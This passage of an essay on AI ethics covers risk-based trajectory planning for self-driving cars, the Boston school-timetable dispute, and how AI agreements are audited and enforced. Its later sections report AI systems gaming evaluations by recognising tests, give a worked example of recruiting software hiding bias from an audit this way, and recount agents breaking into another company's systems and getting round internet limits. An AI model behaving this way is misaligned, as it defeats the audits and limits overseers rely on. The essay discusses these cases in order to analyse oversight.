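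People may also find it easier to agree about risks than about deaths. In earlier research by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, passengers had a personal incentive to ride in cars that protected them no matter what. Sebastian Krügel reports an experiment on everyday risk in which participants were willing to take some risk themselves to benefit other road users. Most people would presumably rather accept a slightly higher chance of an accident than agree to die in one. But participants in an experiment do not have to buy the car, so the result may overstate how generous customers would be.

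### Principles with weights

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned the risk approach into software that steers a simulated car. Lütge did not co-write this paper, but the planner builds on *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, an earlier article in which he, Johannes Betz and the same three researchers worked out the ethics of risk.

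The software first generates many trajectories, which are paths the car could follow over the next few moments, each with its own speeds. For every trajectory, it estimates the risk to each road user by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm the collision would do. It derives these probabilities from a neural network's predictions of where other road users may move.

The software rates harm on a scale from 0 to 1. An important factor is how abruptly a collision changes a person's speed. Let *u* be the speed of road users A and B relative to each other, which depends on how fast each is moving and the angle at which they meet. The change for A is *u* multiplied by B's share of their combined mass *m*:

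$$u\cdot\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}$$

If a car of 1,500 kg hits a standing pedestrian of 75 kg at 10 metres per second, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. Geisslinger and colleagues used American accident records to estimate how often such changes cause serious injury, with separate models for people inside vehicles and people without protection. They deliberately left out age, sex and quality of life, as the German commission requires. This makes the estimates less accurate, but it means that old and young pedestrians get the same treatment.

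Next, the software checks each trajectory against a maximum acceptable risk. It may choose a trajectory above this limit only if it has no valid alternative. If overtaking a cyclist would put someone at too much risk, the car stays behind. Unlike a total, the limit protects individuals, because no amount of time saved by other people can justify exceeding it.

Among the valid trajectories, the car takes the one with the lowest total cost for risk, travel time and comfort. If none is valid, it considers only risk. Four principles determine the cost of risk:

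$$J_{\text{Risk}}=w_BJ_B+w_EJ_E+w_MJ_M-w_BJ_R$$

*J<sub>B</sub>* is the average risk to all road users. *J<sub>E</sub>* is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, so it penalises inequality. *J<sub>M</sub>* represents maximin and depends on the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. Leben instead applies maximin to chances of survival. *J<sub>R</sub>* reduces the weight of risks to people who are responsible for them, and each *w* is the weight given to a principle.

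An invented example shows how the first three terms interact. A car is overtaking a cyclist while a lorry approaches in the opposite lane. The car can keep left, nearer the lorry, or keep right, nearer the cyclist. The risks are in units of one in 10,000, and the example leaves out the lorry driver, travel time and comfort.

| | Keep left | Keep right |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger's risk | 4 | 1 |
| Cyclist's risk | 4 | 6 |
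| Average risk (*J<sub>B</sub>*) | 4 | 3.5 |
| Difference in risk (*J<sub>E</sub>*) | 0 | 5 |
| Greatest possible harm, from 0 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Keeping right gives a better average outcome, but keeping left gives a more equal one. If the average and equality have the same weight and nothing else counts, the penalty is 4 for keeping left and 8.5 for keeping right, so the car keeps left. It would keep right only if equality had less than a tenth of the weight of the average.

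The greatest possible harm also favours keeping right, because a collision with the lorry would be worse than one with the cyclist. But a harm of 0.8 is much larger than risks of a few in 10,000, so Geisslinger and colleagues raise this term to a power of at least 1 to stop it from dominating the others. A power of 30 reduces 0.8 to about 12.4 in 10,000, and a power of 40 reduces it to about 1.3 in 10,000. Both make 0.6 negligible. At equal weights, a power of 30 gives totals of 16.4 in 10,000 for keeping left and 8.5 for keeping right, so the car keeps right. With a power of 40, the totals are 5.3 and 8.5 and the car keeps left, so the choice of exponent decides here who bears more of the risk.

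A maximum acceptable risk of 5 in 10,000 would change the decision. It would rule out the right-hand path whatever the weights, because the cyclist's risk there is 6 in 10,000.

### Who is responsible for the danger

The responsibility principle comes from concerns about fairness and incentives. If pedestrians know that cars will always stop, some may step into the road whenever they like. The planner therefore gives less weight to the risk to someone who breaks a traffic rule, though it never ignores it completely. Drivers of heavy vehicles also bear a small share of responsibility however well they behave, because their vehicles create most of the danger on the road.

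The car's software cannot determine why someone ran into the car's path. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that it treats a careless pedestrian and one running for his life alike, even though the two differ morally. They leave it to future research and public deliberation to decide how much responsibility each violation carries. A child chasing a ball is a harder case, because the planner ignores age to treat people equally, but most people would hold a child less responsible than an adult.

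### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared three versions of the planner in 2,000 scenarios from cities, countryside and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. Some scenarios came from recordings of real traffic, and others were designed to be dangerous. The ethical version gave all principles equal weight, the selfish version minimised only the risk to its own car, and the standard version ignored risk. The other simulated road users did not react to the car, so the researchers left the responsibility principle out of the test.

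Most risks were close to zero, so the comparison focused on the 100 highest for each group. Both versions that considered risk were safer for everybody than the standard one. The ethical version exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less risk than the selfish version. It shifted some risk to its own car, but the increase was smaller than the benefit to vulnerable road users. If real cars behaved the same way, passengers would give up rather little by agreeing to a fair distribution of risk.

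The accidents in the simulation support this conclusion less firmly. The ethical and selfish versions did similar amounts of harm to vulnerable road users, the people the planner most needed to protect. Geisslinger and colleagues blame inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents, and they may be right. But the accidents are a more independent test than the risk figures, which come from the same model that the ethical version uses to choose its path. It would be surprising if the ethical version did badly on those figures.

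Other researchers have since revised the method. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) builds on the planner with a network meant to predict other road users' movements more accurately, since every later step depends on those predictions. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) evaluates a car's possible paths by how well they fit the reasons of the people involved. In the overtaking example, a cyclist has reason to want space and a passenger has reason to want to arrive on time, but a single figure for risk leaves out the passenger's reason. The debate about dilemmas also continues. In *Enter Technico*, Hölzer (2025) returns to their role in policy from a technically informed perspective.

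### Setting the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues chose equal weights only as an example. They think a social consensus among all road users should set the real weights and the maximum acceptable risk, and they propose user studies of which values people prefer. Their approach starts with principles and expert recommendations, but it still needs something like Rahwan's surveys at the end. A survey about weights would avoid the worst feature of the Moral Machine, since nobody would have to say whether an executive's life is worth more than a homeless person's. But few people have a considered opinion about an exponent of 30 or 40, so the researchers would have to show them what each setting does on the road.

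They also suggest that different countries, cultures or even individuals may want different settings, and they call user choice an important requirement. Letting each owner choose would be hard to reconcile with a consensus among all road users. An owner who gives more weight to her own safety gets most of the benefit, while the cyclists she passes face more risk and cannot change the settings. Manufacturers would have a reason to offer her that option, since a rival could attract her with it. Owners might still choose freely among settings for comfort and travel time, provided that nobody else's risk rises.

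## Must values be measurable? One case decided both ways

Geisslinger and colleagues' software can compare a cyclist's risk with a passenger's because it expresses both as numbers. Häußermann and Lütge object to requiring that values be quantifiable in AI ethics generally. They argue that this would exclude some values and leave stakeholders with less to discuss. A mother who wants to be at home when her seven-year-old returns from school knows this matters to her, but she can hardly say how many points it is worth.

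Rahwan's article gives them some grounds for the complaint. Rahwan wants metrics for judging AI against "quantifiable human values", and he wants to quantify externalities before anyone negotiates over them. Negotiators might therefore never consider a harm that nobody has estimated. He also endorses the publisher Tim O'Reilly's account of "algorithmic regulation", which requires real-time measurement of whether a policy is achieving its aim.

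But Rahwan adds that identifying and negotiating the aim is itself a difficult problem, and he leaves the method of negotiation open. Voters need only rank the options, and people can agree on a fundamental right without ranking anything. He also admits that harms are hard to quantify when they arise through long, indirect causal chains. It would be unfair to read him as saying that only numbers count, but he says little about how to treat the harms he cannot quantify.

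### Counting, measuring and pricing

Part of the dispute comes from the word "quantify", which can mean measuring each value separately or weighing values against each other. Suppose a school district wants no young child to travel home after dark. An auditor can count the children who do, and she doesn't have to judge how much daylight matters. The district can also measure how many minutes of sleep teenagers lose to early starts. It needs a common scale only if it wants to trade one against the other, for instance by treating ten minutes of a teenager's sleep as equal to one child's trip home in the dark.

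Rahwan's audits rely on counts, his estimates of externalities on measurements, and his crowdsourced exchange rates on how much of one value people would give up for another. Häußermann and Lütge's objection is strongest against the exchange rates. It is much weaker against counting, because any agreement needs some way to check whether people keep it. For example, a recruiting community that required vendors to publish their rejection rates would also be relying on numbers.

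Philosophers call two values incommensurable if no common unit measures both. A standard argument that some values are incommensurable starts from hard choices. Suppose a mother cannot decide between a timetable that lets her teenage son sleep until seven and one that lets her be at home for her younger child. If she valued the two exactly equally, five more minutes of sleep should decide it. Often they don't, which suggests that neither option is better and that they aren't equal either. A sceptic can answer that one is better and she doesn't know which. On either view, a survey that forces her to choose will record a preference she does not firmly hold. Similarly, people who answered the kidney questions repeatedly were least consistent when the patients were nearly equal by their own standards.

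The district still has to choose a timetable, and any choice weighs sleep against afternoons, even if nobody writes the weights down. Defenders of measurement also reply that officials easily ignore a harm that has no figure. An official who sees a column for bus costs but none for family life will probably save money on buses. This gives Häußermann and Lütge reason to distrust her spreadsheet, but a defender of measurement would add a column for family life.

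### Boston's school timetable

Boston's public schools had tried for decades to change their start times, but the times determine how many buses the city needs, and nobody had found a better timetable that the district could afford. In 2017 the district held a competition, which a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won. The team's algorithm took about thirty minutes to plan routes that had taken weeks, according to law professor Ellen Goodman's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019).

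The researchers then worked with the district on new start times. They wanted young children to get home before dark and teenagers to start later, because research suggested that early starts harm teenagers' health. They also tried to protect special education, keep costs down and share out the good start times more fairly.

The most desirable slot was between 8 and 9 in the morning. It was the most common slot only among white students, and only 39% of them had it. Under the plan, about 54% of students in every major racial and ethnic group would have had it. By this measure white students would also have gained, by about 15 percentage points.

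To achieve this, the algorithm changed the start times of 84% of schools, some by two hours or more. Officials said they had to move elementary classes earlier to control transport costs, as GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017) reports. Parents replied that they would have to pay for more after-school care. Some start times would have moved from 9:30 to 7:15, and families with children of different ages might have had to manage three bus schedules.

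The school committee approved the policy unanimously. *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* (Bertsimas and colleagues, 2019) describes it as the city's first reform of start times in 30 years. When the district published each school's new times, more than 8,000 people signed a petition against them, and parents filled a committee meeting, carrying signs such as "Families over algorithms". Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the new times on 22 December 2017. He wrote that they had disrupted family schedules more than the district intended, in a letter printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*. The district kept the new bus routes, which saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year, but gave up the fairer timetable and as much as $15 million in savings.

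Joi Ito's *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* could be read as showing that privileged parents defeated a fair plan. Ito had co-signed a newspaper article criticising the city's process, but changed his mind after meeting the researchers, who showed him a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all of them were white, although white families made up only about 15% of the school population. Ito writes that the plan was much better for most people, and that the families who were happy with it probably paid less attention.

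However, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People and a civil rights lawyers' group also opposed the plan. They argued that poorer households have less flexibility and would find it harder to adjust to the new times. A parent who works from home can collect a child at 1:30, but one with fixed shifts may be unable to. The district had measured how many students in each group got a good slot, but an equal share of good slots does not mean that families can adjust equally well.

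Officials had consulted about 10,000 people, but the Dorchester Reporter's *Outcry over start times at BPS meeting in Mattapan* says there was no public debate on the times themselves. Chang admitted that the outreach "was not deep enough". The researchers knew from surveys that some families in every school would dislike any change, but the strength of the reaction surprised them. They seem to have known roughly who would be unhappy, but not how badly the new times would affect those families.

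Häußermann and Lütge could cite Boston as a case where the numbers left out something important. A defender of measurement could answer that only the numbers showed what the quieter families stood to gain. Anyone who listened only to the protests would not have known about the 54%.

### Two plans and four ways to choose

An example with invented figures shows how much the outcome depends on the method of decision. Suppose a city must choose between two school timetables, and somebody can score what each group gains or loses compared with today. Plan A gives teenagers a much later start and saves a lot of money, but disrupts the families of young pupils. Plan B changes fewer schools and makes smaller changes. For simplicity, nobody belongs to more than one group, so "taxpayers" means residents who have no child at school and do not drive a bus.

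| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | +8 | +2 |
| Families of young pupils | −4 | +1 |
| Drivers | −1 | +1 |
| Taxpayers | +4 | +1 |
| Total | +7 | +5 |

Plan A has the larger total, and it also wins a vote if teenagers' households and taxpayers are 65% of the voters, since both groups do better under A. But it fails the test of mutual advantage because it leaves families and drivers worse off than they are now. Plan B passes that test. If all four groups are equally well off today, B is also better under maximin, since its worst result is a gain of 1 and A's is a loss of 4.

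If the groups start from different positions, maximin may favour A. Suppose teenagers are at 5 today and everyone else is at 20. Plan A raises the teenagers to 13 and plan B only to 7, and they remain the worst-off group under both plans. Mutual advantage still favours B, because it compares each group only with its own position today. Chang described Boston's existing times as unfair because of "a legacy of historical decisions", so the starting positions were part of the dispute.

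An economist might suggest that the winners under plan A compensate the losers. Families and drivers lose 5 points between them, and taxpayers gain only 4, so taxpayers could not cover the losses alone. The teenagers gain 8, but in sleep, which they can't transfer. Their parents could make up the difference with slightly more than 1 point's worth of money if taxpayers gave up almost all of their gain. But the city would then be charging parents for a healthier school day, including parents who can't afford it.

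Rahwan's framework could lead to either plan, because he does not say which method should settle a negotiation. Deliberative order ethics leads to plan B, or to no change if the parties fail to agree. To avoid losses to other people, plan B gives up three quarters of the benefit teenagers would get under plan A, which is a large sacrifice.

### When the survey gets a loss wrong

Now suppose the survey records the families' loss under plan A as 1 when it is really 4. Perhaps its questions covered what parents would spend on after-school care but not which evenings they would lose or whether they would have to change jobs. The city proposes to pay families 2 and drivers 1.5 out of the taxpayers' gain.

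| | Recorded gain | Payment | Recorded result | Real result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | +8 | 0 | +8 | +8 |
| Families of young pupils | −1 | +2 | +1 | −2 |
| Drivers | −1 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Taxpayers | +4 | −3.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Every group now seems to gain, so the plan appears to pass the test of mutual advantage, but the families actually lose 2 points. Nobody lied, and the arithmetic is correct. Häußermann and Lütge's objection fits this case well, because the missing 3 points are the kind of loss a questionnaire leaves out.

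When an official applies the test to survey results, the parties no longer judge their own gains. If the families negotiate for themselves, they will refuse any payment below 4. The drivers also need at least 1, and the taxpayers have only 4 to give, so plan A fails.

The families can protect themselves in this way only if they know what the plan would do to them, so people who deliberate need forecasts as much as people who answer surveys do. Some Boston parents may have accepted earlier starts in principle until they saw the new time for their own child's school. If they had deliberated for a week before the district published the times, they might have agreed to a loss they hadn't foreseen.

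Parties can also misstate their losses on purpose. If the families lose 1 but claim to lose 4, the taxpayers again cannot afford to compensate everyone. The city then drops the plan, even though payments of slightly more than 1 each to the families and the drivers would have left every group better off. Other people are more likely to believe families who can show childcare bills or a diary of their afternoons, so a group whose losses are hard to measure may need some measurement to be taken seriously.

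### When one group holds out

Even a plan that benefits everybody can fail if everybody has to agree to it. The drivers gain 1 from plan B, but they know that nobody gains anything without their consent. Suppose they demand 0.9 from the taxpayers in return for it. The taxpayers would still gain 0.1, so they would rather agree than lose the plan. But if the families make the same demand, the two demands total 1.8, which is more than the taxpayers' gain of 1. The taxpayers refuse, and the city loses a plan worth 5 points.

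Delay also hurts some groups more than others, as it did in the recruiting example. The drivers can work under the old timetable for years, but with every year of talks, another class of teenagers misses its chance of more sleep.

Requiring unanimity also protects an unfair timetable. If a district's buses can serve only a limited number of schools between 8 and 9, giving that slot to one school means taking it from another. Some families who have the slot now will lose it under any fairer arrangement, and with a veto they could block every such arrangement. Boston's planners reduced this conflict by putting more students into the desirable slot, but they did not eliminate it.

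Boston did not require unanimity, yet organised opponents stopped the plan. Families who liked it had no comparable way to insist on it. The Boston Teachers Union welcomed the withdrawal but said it would be difficult news for the many families who were happy about later high school starts, and for the schools whose day ends after 4:10.

Better explanation might have helped. Ito thinks people who understood the algorithm's purpose would have agreed that the new timetable was better on the whole, though he doubts privileged families would have given up their good start times voluntarily. Goodman thinks people who lose from a redistribution will probably always object, however well officials explain it. The two views are compatible, since a father can believe a timetable is better for the city and still sign a petition against it because his daughter would start school at 7:15.

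### Combining measurement with deliberation

Two of the Boston researchers, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, later worked on the same problem in San Francisco with Zhen Lian. A California law required later starts for older students, and the district asked for help in December 2020. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue works, the researchers stopped looking for the single best timetable. They used a simpler estimate of bus costs, which let them produce a timetable in tens of seconds instead of half an hour. Policymakers could then tick the constraints they cared about in a spreadsheet and compare the options that met them. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, the researchers' article, reports that the district changed the times of all 133 schools in 2021 and saved more than $5 million a year in transport costs.

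This approach avoids part of the difficulty about prices, because an official can set a rule without first saying what a child's afternoon is worth. She can require that no elementary school closes before 2 pm and use the software to measure the effect on the bus budget. If the rule adds, say, $400,000 a year, she can judge whether to pay it without pretending that $400,000 is the value of the afternoons.

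INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that most of the nearly 28,000 elementary school parents and staff in a later survey approved of the new times. The spreadsheet probably explains only part of this approval. The law left the district less choice about whether to act, and the schools were reopening after a year of remote lessons, when families had fewer routines to disrupt. A majority can also approve of a timetable that seriously harms a minority. In a student project at Georgia Tech (2023), the average satisfaction score was 3.26 overall, but 3.41 among Asian families and 2.98 among African American families. The gap is small, but an official who saw only the overall score would miss it.

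In San Francisco, policymakers ticked the boxes, so the district had given its officials a better tool without forming anything like an economic community. Another project, on the zones that determine which schools children can attend, tries to involve more people. Georgia Tech's *Optimization Meets Participation* points out that planners usually ask stakeholders for their preferences before showing them any feasible map. The researchers want stakeholders to explore and select the constraints themselves, while the software generates zones that meet them. Often no map can meet all the ideal constraints, so people have to decide which to relax.

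Deliberation has a specific role in such a design. Suppose parents want no school to start before 8, drivers want no split shifts and taxpayers want no extra buses, and the software finds timetables that meet any two of these demands but none that meets all three. The parties can then discuss which demand to relax and what its supporters should get in return, instead of arguing, perhaps for months, about a timetable that cannot exist. They can also point out harms that the software has left out, such as effects on evenings, which the survey of families did not cover.

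Such a process may still produce a less fair result. Goodman thinks that if Boston's families had worked with an early version of the model, they might have put stability first, which would have meant less equity. They could at least have seen from the measurements who was worse off because of that choice. Goodman also wants a tool that lets a family see how changing its own result would affect everyone else, and some recourse for people who are unhappy with theirs.

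Combined designs also need a rule for hold-outs. A city could allow a group to veto a plan only if an independent estimate shows that the group would lose from it. The drivers could not block plan B to extract more money, because they gain from it. But if the estimate relied on the faulty survey, it would show the families gaining 1 once the city had promised them 2, so they could not block plan A. The city could reduce this danger by letting them challenge the estimate beforehand and by reviewing the timetable after a year, when they would have actual losses to report. It could then raise the payment or move the school day back, although neither would help a mother who had already given up her job.

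## What makes firms keep the agreement

A city that agrees on a school timetable also runs the buses, and parents notice within a day if it doesn't keep to the timetable. But companies run most AI systems, and the people affected may never learn whether the software follows the rules a company accepted. The company may also earn more by breaking them. As Loriga argues in *The ethics of regulation* (2026), quoting Hobbes's "Covenants, without the sword, are but words", a social contract for AI therefore needs an enforcer and a way to hold people accountable.

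### Between the law and the single firm

Häußermann and Lütge place society-in-the-loop at the level of legislation. They want their own procedure to work at a level between the law and individual firms, and to produce soft law.

In recruiting, a legislature might forbid employers to discriminate against parents and leave the courts to punish those who do. The recruiting community could then decide what this means for software, for instance that vendors must not mark applicants down for career gaps. Each employer would still have to choose who reads the borderline applications. The people who write these middle-level rules know the software and can revise a rule in months, when a legislature might need years. But joining is voluntary, and a vendor that stays out doesn't have to pay for audits and can sell its product more cheaply.

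Soft law carries no fine, which is awkward for a theory built on order ethics, where the two competing firms took care over safety only once a fine applied to both. The pressure to comply has to come from somewhere else. The retail chains could refuse to buy from vendors outside the agreement. If an audit costs a vendor €50,000 a year and contracts worth €200,000 in profit depend on it, the vendor will pay for the audit. However, each chain would be tempted to leave enforcement to the others, since applicants can hardly tell its software from its rivals'.

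### Catching a system that recognises the test

Someone has to detect a breach before anyone can punish it. For this, Rahwan relies on audits of a system's behaviour, oversight programs that check other programs, and continuous monitoring. Outsiders can sometimes do this without the company's help. He cites browser plug-ins that let researchers check the information online advertising platforms give advertisers and exposed problems with its accuracy.

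In 2017 he also warned that a system might cheat on a test. Some carmakers had installed "defeat devices", which let a car pass its emissions test and then pollute more on the road. A self-driving car's software might similarly detect that a simulation contains unusually many ethical dilemmas and behave differently than it would in traffic. Evaluations in 2025 and 2026 found that some language models can often detect when they are being tested, and that this sometimes changes their behavior.

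If recruiting software can recognise made-up applications, an audit that uses them can miss most of its bias. Suppose the software passes half of the applicants without a career gap but only 30% of equally qualified applicants with one. An auditor submits 500 made-up applications of each kind. If the software treats them like real ones, it passes 250 without a gap and 150 with one, and the bias is obvious. Now suppose it recognises 80% of the made-up applications and passes half of those whether or not they have a gap. It then passes 250 without a gap and 230 with one. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about 16, so the auditor has no good evidence of bias. With a much larger audit, she would detect the bias but still estimate it at a fifth of its real size.

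Rahwan proposes continuing to monitor systems in real use. Software can then no longer pass by behaving well only during a test, but the auditor no longer controls the applications. Real applicants with career gaps may have different qualifications from the others, and the vendor can always blame a difference in pass rates on that. The auditor could mix made-up applications with the real ones, if the employer agrees not to warn the vendor. This probably combines the advantages of both methods, though it wastes some of the employer's time.

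People who work with a system can also monitor it. In one of Loriga's examples, a hospital uses AI to decide which patients most urgently need intensive care. A nurse notices that it keeps ranking elderly patients with certain symptoms too low. She overrides the ranking and files a report, which goes to the supplier and an independent public body at the same time, so the supplier cannot hide it. The nurse can notice the pattern because she sees many patients, unlike a rejected job applicant, who knows only about her own case.

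Oversight programs could look for such patterns automatically. Rahwan compares these programs to spam filters, but people use spam filters on other people's messages. A company that runs an oversight program on its own product has a conflict of interest, because a warning might delay a launch, so someone else should control the program.

Finding a breach also does little good if the supplier faces no consequences. Loriga proposes that an independent task force assess AI systems at random and give a supplier whose system fails a set time to fix it. A supplier that missed the deadline would pay a recurring penalty based on the system's revenue. This penalty is easy to calculate, but it doesn't depend on what the supplier gains by breaking the rule. If a system earns €10 million a year and the yearly penalty is 1%, a supplier that saves €300,000 by ignoring the rule will pay the €100,000 penalty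 rather than comply.

### Pledges and pauses in 2026

Order ethicists claim that a firm cannot afford to restrain itself for long unless the same rule binds its competitors. In 2026, the companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, provided a test of this claim that Häußermann and Lütge could not have carried out when they wrote in 2021.

The AI developer Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge when it rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge had bound only Anthropic, which could rewrite it at any time. An order ethicist would have expected this outcome, since a company without a lead is in much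 the same position as a firm that takes care while its rival cuts corners.

Other events that year count against the claim. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it reports in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after another agent got round limits on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause most other work in which its most capable models use tools. It also shelved a model it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

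No common rule required any of this, and rivals were free to carry on, so the claim is false if it means that no firm ever restrains itself alone. But both companies had just seen their own systems break into other organisations' computers. A developer cannot easily sell a model that might attack its customers, so some of this restraint was probably in the companies' commercial interest. The August pauses were also short. A voluntary pause of a year, long enough for a rival to catch up, would be much stronger evidence against order ethics.

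In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers admit outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Of these, Anthropic committed on its own only to admitting evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment, the news agency ANI reported, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down. A developer gives up relatively little by admitting evaluators, but it could lose the market by slowing down. Amodei's essay thus separates what a company can do alone from what it will do only with others, which is roughly where an order ethicist would draw the line.

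Whether a developer benefits from pausing depends on how many others join. Suppose there are six large developers, and each one that pauses prevents accident damage worth 2 to each of the six. A developer that pauses alone loses 30 in sales. If all six pause, they lose customers only to developers outside the agreement.

| | Accident costs avoided | Sales lost | Result for each developer that pauses |
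|---|---|---|---|
| One developer pauses alone | 2 | 30 | −28 |
| All six pause, outsiders are weak | 12 | 5 | +7 |
| All six pause, outsiders are strong | 12 | 15 | −3 |

In this example, a rule does not have to bind every competitor if the outsiders are weak enough, but it still needs a penalty. A developer that promises to pause but secretly continues avoids 10 in accident costs because the other five pause, and it loses no sales. If it kept its promise, it would gain only 7.

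An agreement to slow down also resembles a cartel, since customers would wait longer for better products. By order ethicists' standard, it would be justified only if people outside the industry also benefited, perhaps by facing fewer attacks. The six developers cannot establish that outsiders would benefit just by agreeing among themselves.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed a two-page accord. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models are to monitor what their models can do and whether they hack into other systems. An internal team and then an external auditor or evaluator are to check that this monitoring works. Both report to an independent board committee, which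 has to make sure the problems get fixed.

No Chinese developer signed, and neither did anyone on behalf of the people who use AI or might be harmed by it. Five days later, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force is to reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and others. These groups may still influence how companies carry out the accord, but they had no part in agreeing to it. In deliberative order ethics, they would have taken part in the negotiations from the start.

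The accord sets no legal penalty for firms that break it. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets up no common auditor and no single method of testing, so one company could pass a test that another would fail. Companies also choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor who reports too many problems may lose a client, and the report goes to the board of the company being audited.

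Members of the task force met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, so an auditor could start work a month before those standards were agreed. Each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the same date, which is a looser commitment. It is too early to say whether the companies will keep these promises.

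Even if the signatories keep the agreement, order ethicists will not have much to explain. The signatories agreed to controls and audits, not to a pause or slowdown, and these measures cost such large companies little compared with what they spend on building models. Companies can keep a promise like this without the threat of a penalty because breaking it would save them so little. The agreement is therefore a weak test of whether voluntary agreements can hold back competition.

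Breaking the accord might later have legal consequences. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name* (2026) that voluntary commitments can shape over time what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that never signed. Suppose a model damages a hospital's computers and the hospital sues. If six competitors all had external auditors, a developer without one might struggle to convince a court that it had been careful. But such a case could take years, and it would help only victims who could show which model had harmed them.

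### A voluntary code backed by a law

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but it is backed by a law. Independent experts drafted the code with contributions from about a thousand participants, including developers, academics and civil society groups, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. These participants were much closer to an economic community than the six companies at the White House, although they had no veto over the experts' draft.

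The EU AI Act applies to every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Developers that sign the code can rely on it to show that they meet their duties under the Act, while those that refuse must show this in another way. Both can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act. A developer therefore gains less by staying out of the code than it would by staying out of a purely private agreement.

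OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the European code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A year later, xAI and Meta both signed the White House accord in full. Meta may have had good reasons to object to the code, but the contrast fits the suspicion that companies sign most readily when a promise has no legal consequences.

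Loriga describes the Act as a first social contract for AI because it has an enforcer, which earlier codes lacked, but doubts how well it will work. Its risk categories are fairly rigid, while a system's uses change. A model built to write text for a cooking website could end up helping with medical diagnosis. Loriga therefore wants regulators to reassess systems periodically and consider how the public has responded to them.

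Loriga also raises a concern from Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt that the Act equates being trustworthy with meeting technical requirements set by experts. A vendor could then meet every requirement and still sell software that applicants have good reason to distrust. Penalties make companies follow a rule as written, so they cannot correct a rule that leaves out what the people affected care about. This is a reason to combine the Act's sanctions with the kind of deliberation Häußermann and Lütge propose.

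### When a promise replaces a law

Critics of industry agreements fear that companies make promises to keep legislators away. Once companies have a code, they can say that a law is unnecessary, or that politicians should wait to see how the code works. Companies benefit from the years of delay even if the code later fails. They can also choose whichever of the many existing codes suits them. Loriga quotes the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who describes organisations picking the ethical principles that justify what they were already doing.

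The White House accord could support this fear or help to answer it. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord, in which the signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". But they set no date for this, and President Trump, who signed with them, had resisted calls for new rules.

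Häußermann and Lütge reply that the agreements they propose must not delay legislation. The condition is sensible, but somebody has to enforce it, and some members of an economic community profit from delay. The employers and vendors in the recruiting example could sincerely promise not to oppose a law and then spend three years discussing the details of the code that is supposed to precede it.

Voluntary rules do sometimes lead to a law. Loriga traces the idea of trustworthy AI in the EU's AI Act back to ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019. A self-assessment checklist followed in 2020, and the EU adopted the Act in 2024. The guidelines gave legislators a vocabulary and a list of requirements to work from. It is hard to know whether they also delayed the law, because nobody can say when the EU would have legislated without them.

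Soft law that succeeds may also lack legitimacy. A code that every vendor follows affects applicants almost as much as a statute, but they cannot vote out the people who wrote it. *Democratic Legitimacy and Soft Law in the EU Legal Order* (Petropoulou Ionescu and Eliantonio, 2021) proposes judging the EU's soft law by whether parliament was involved, how transparent it is, how well people could participate, and whether anyone can have it reviewed. The White House accord does badly on most of these. Its text is public, but Congress had no part in it, only companies negotiated with the government, and a person harmed by a model has no obvious way to challenge the accord.

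A recruiting code could do better, especially with the published reasons and the right to appeal that Wong's procedure requires. The community could also send the code to a parliamentary committee before it takes effect. That would reduce the risk of delay too, because legislators would know what the code covers and when to expect results.

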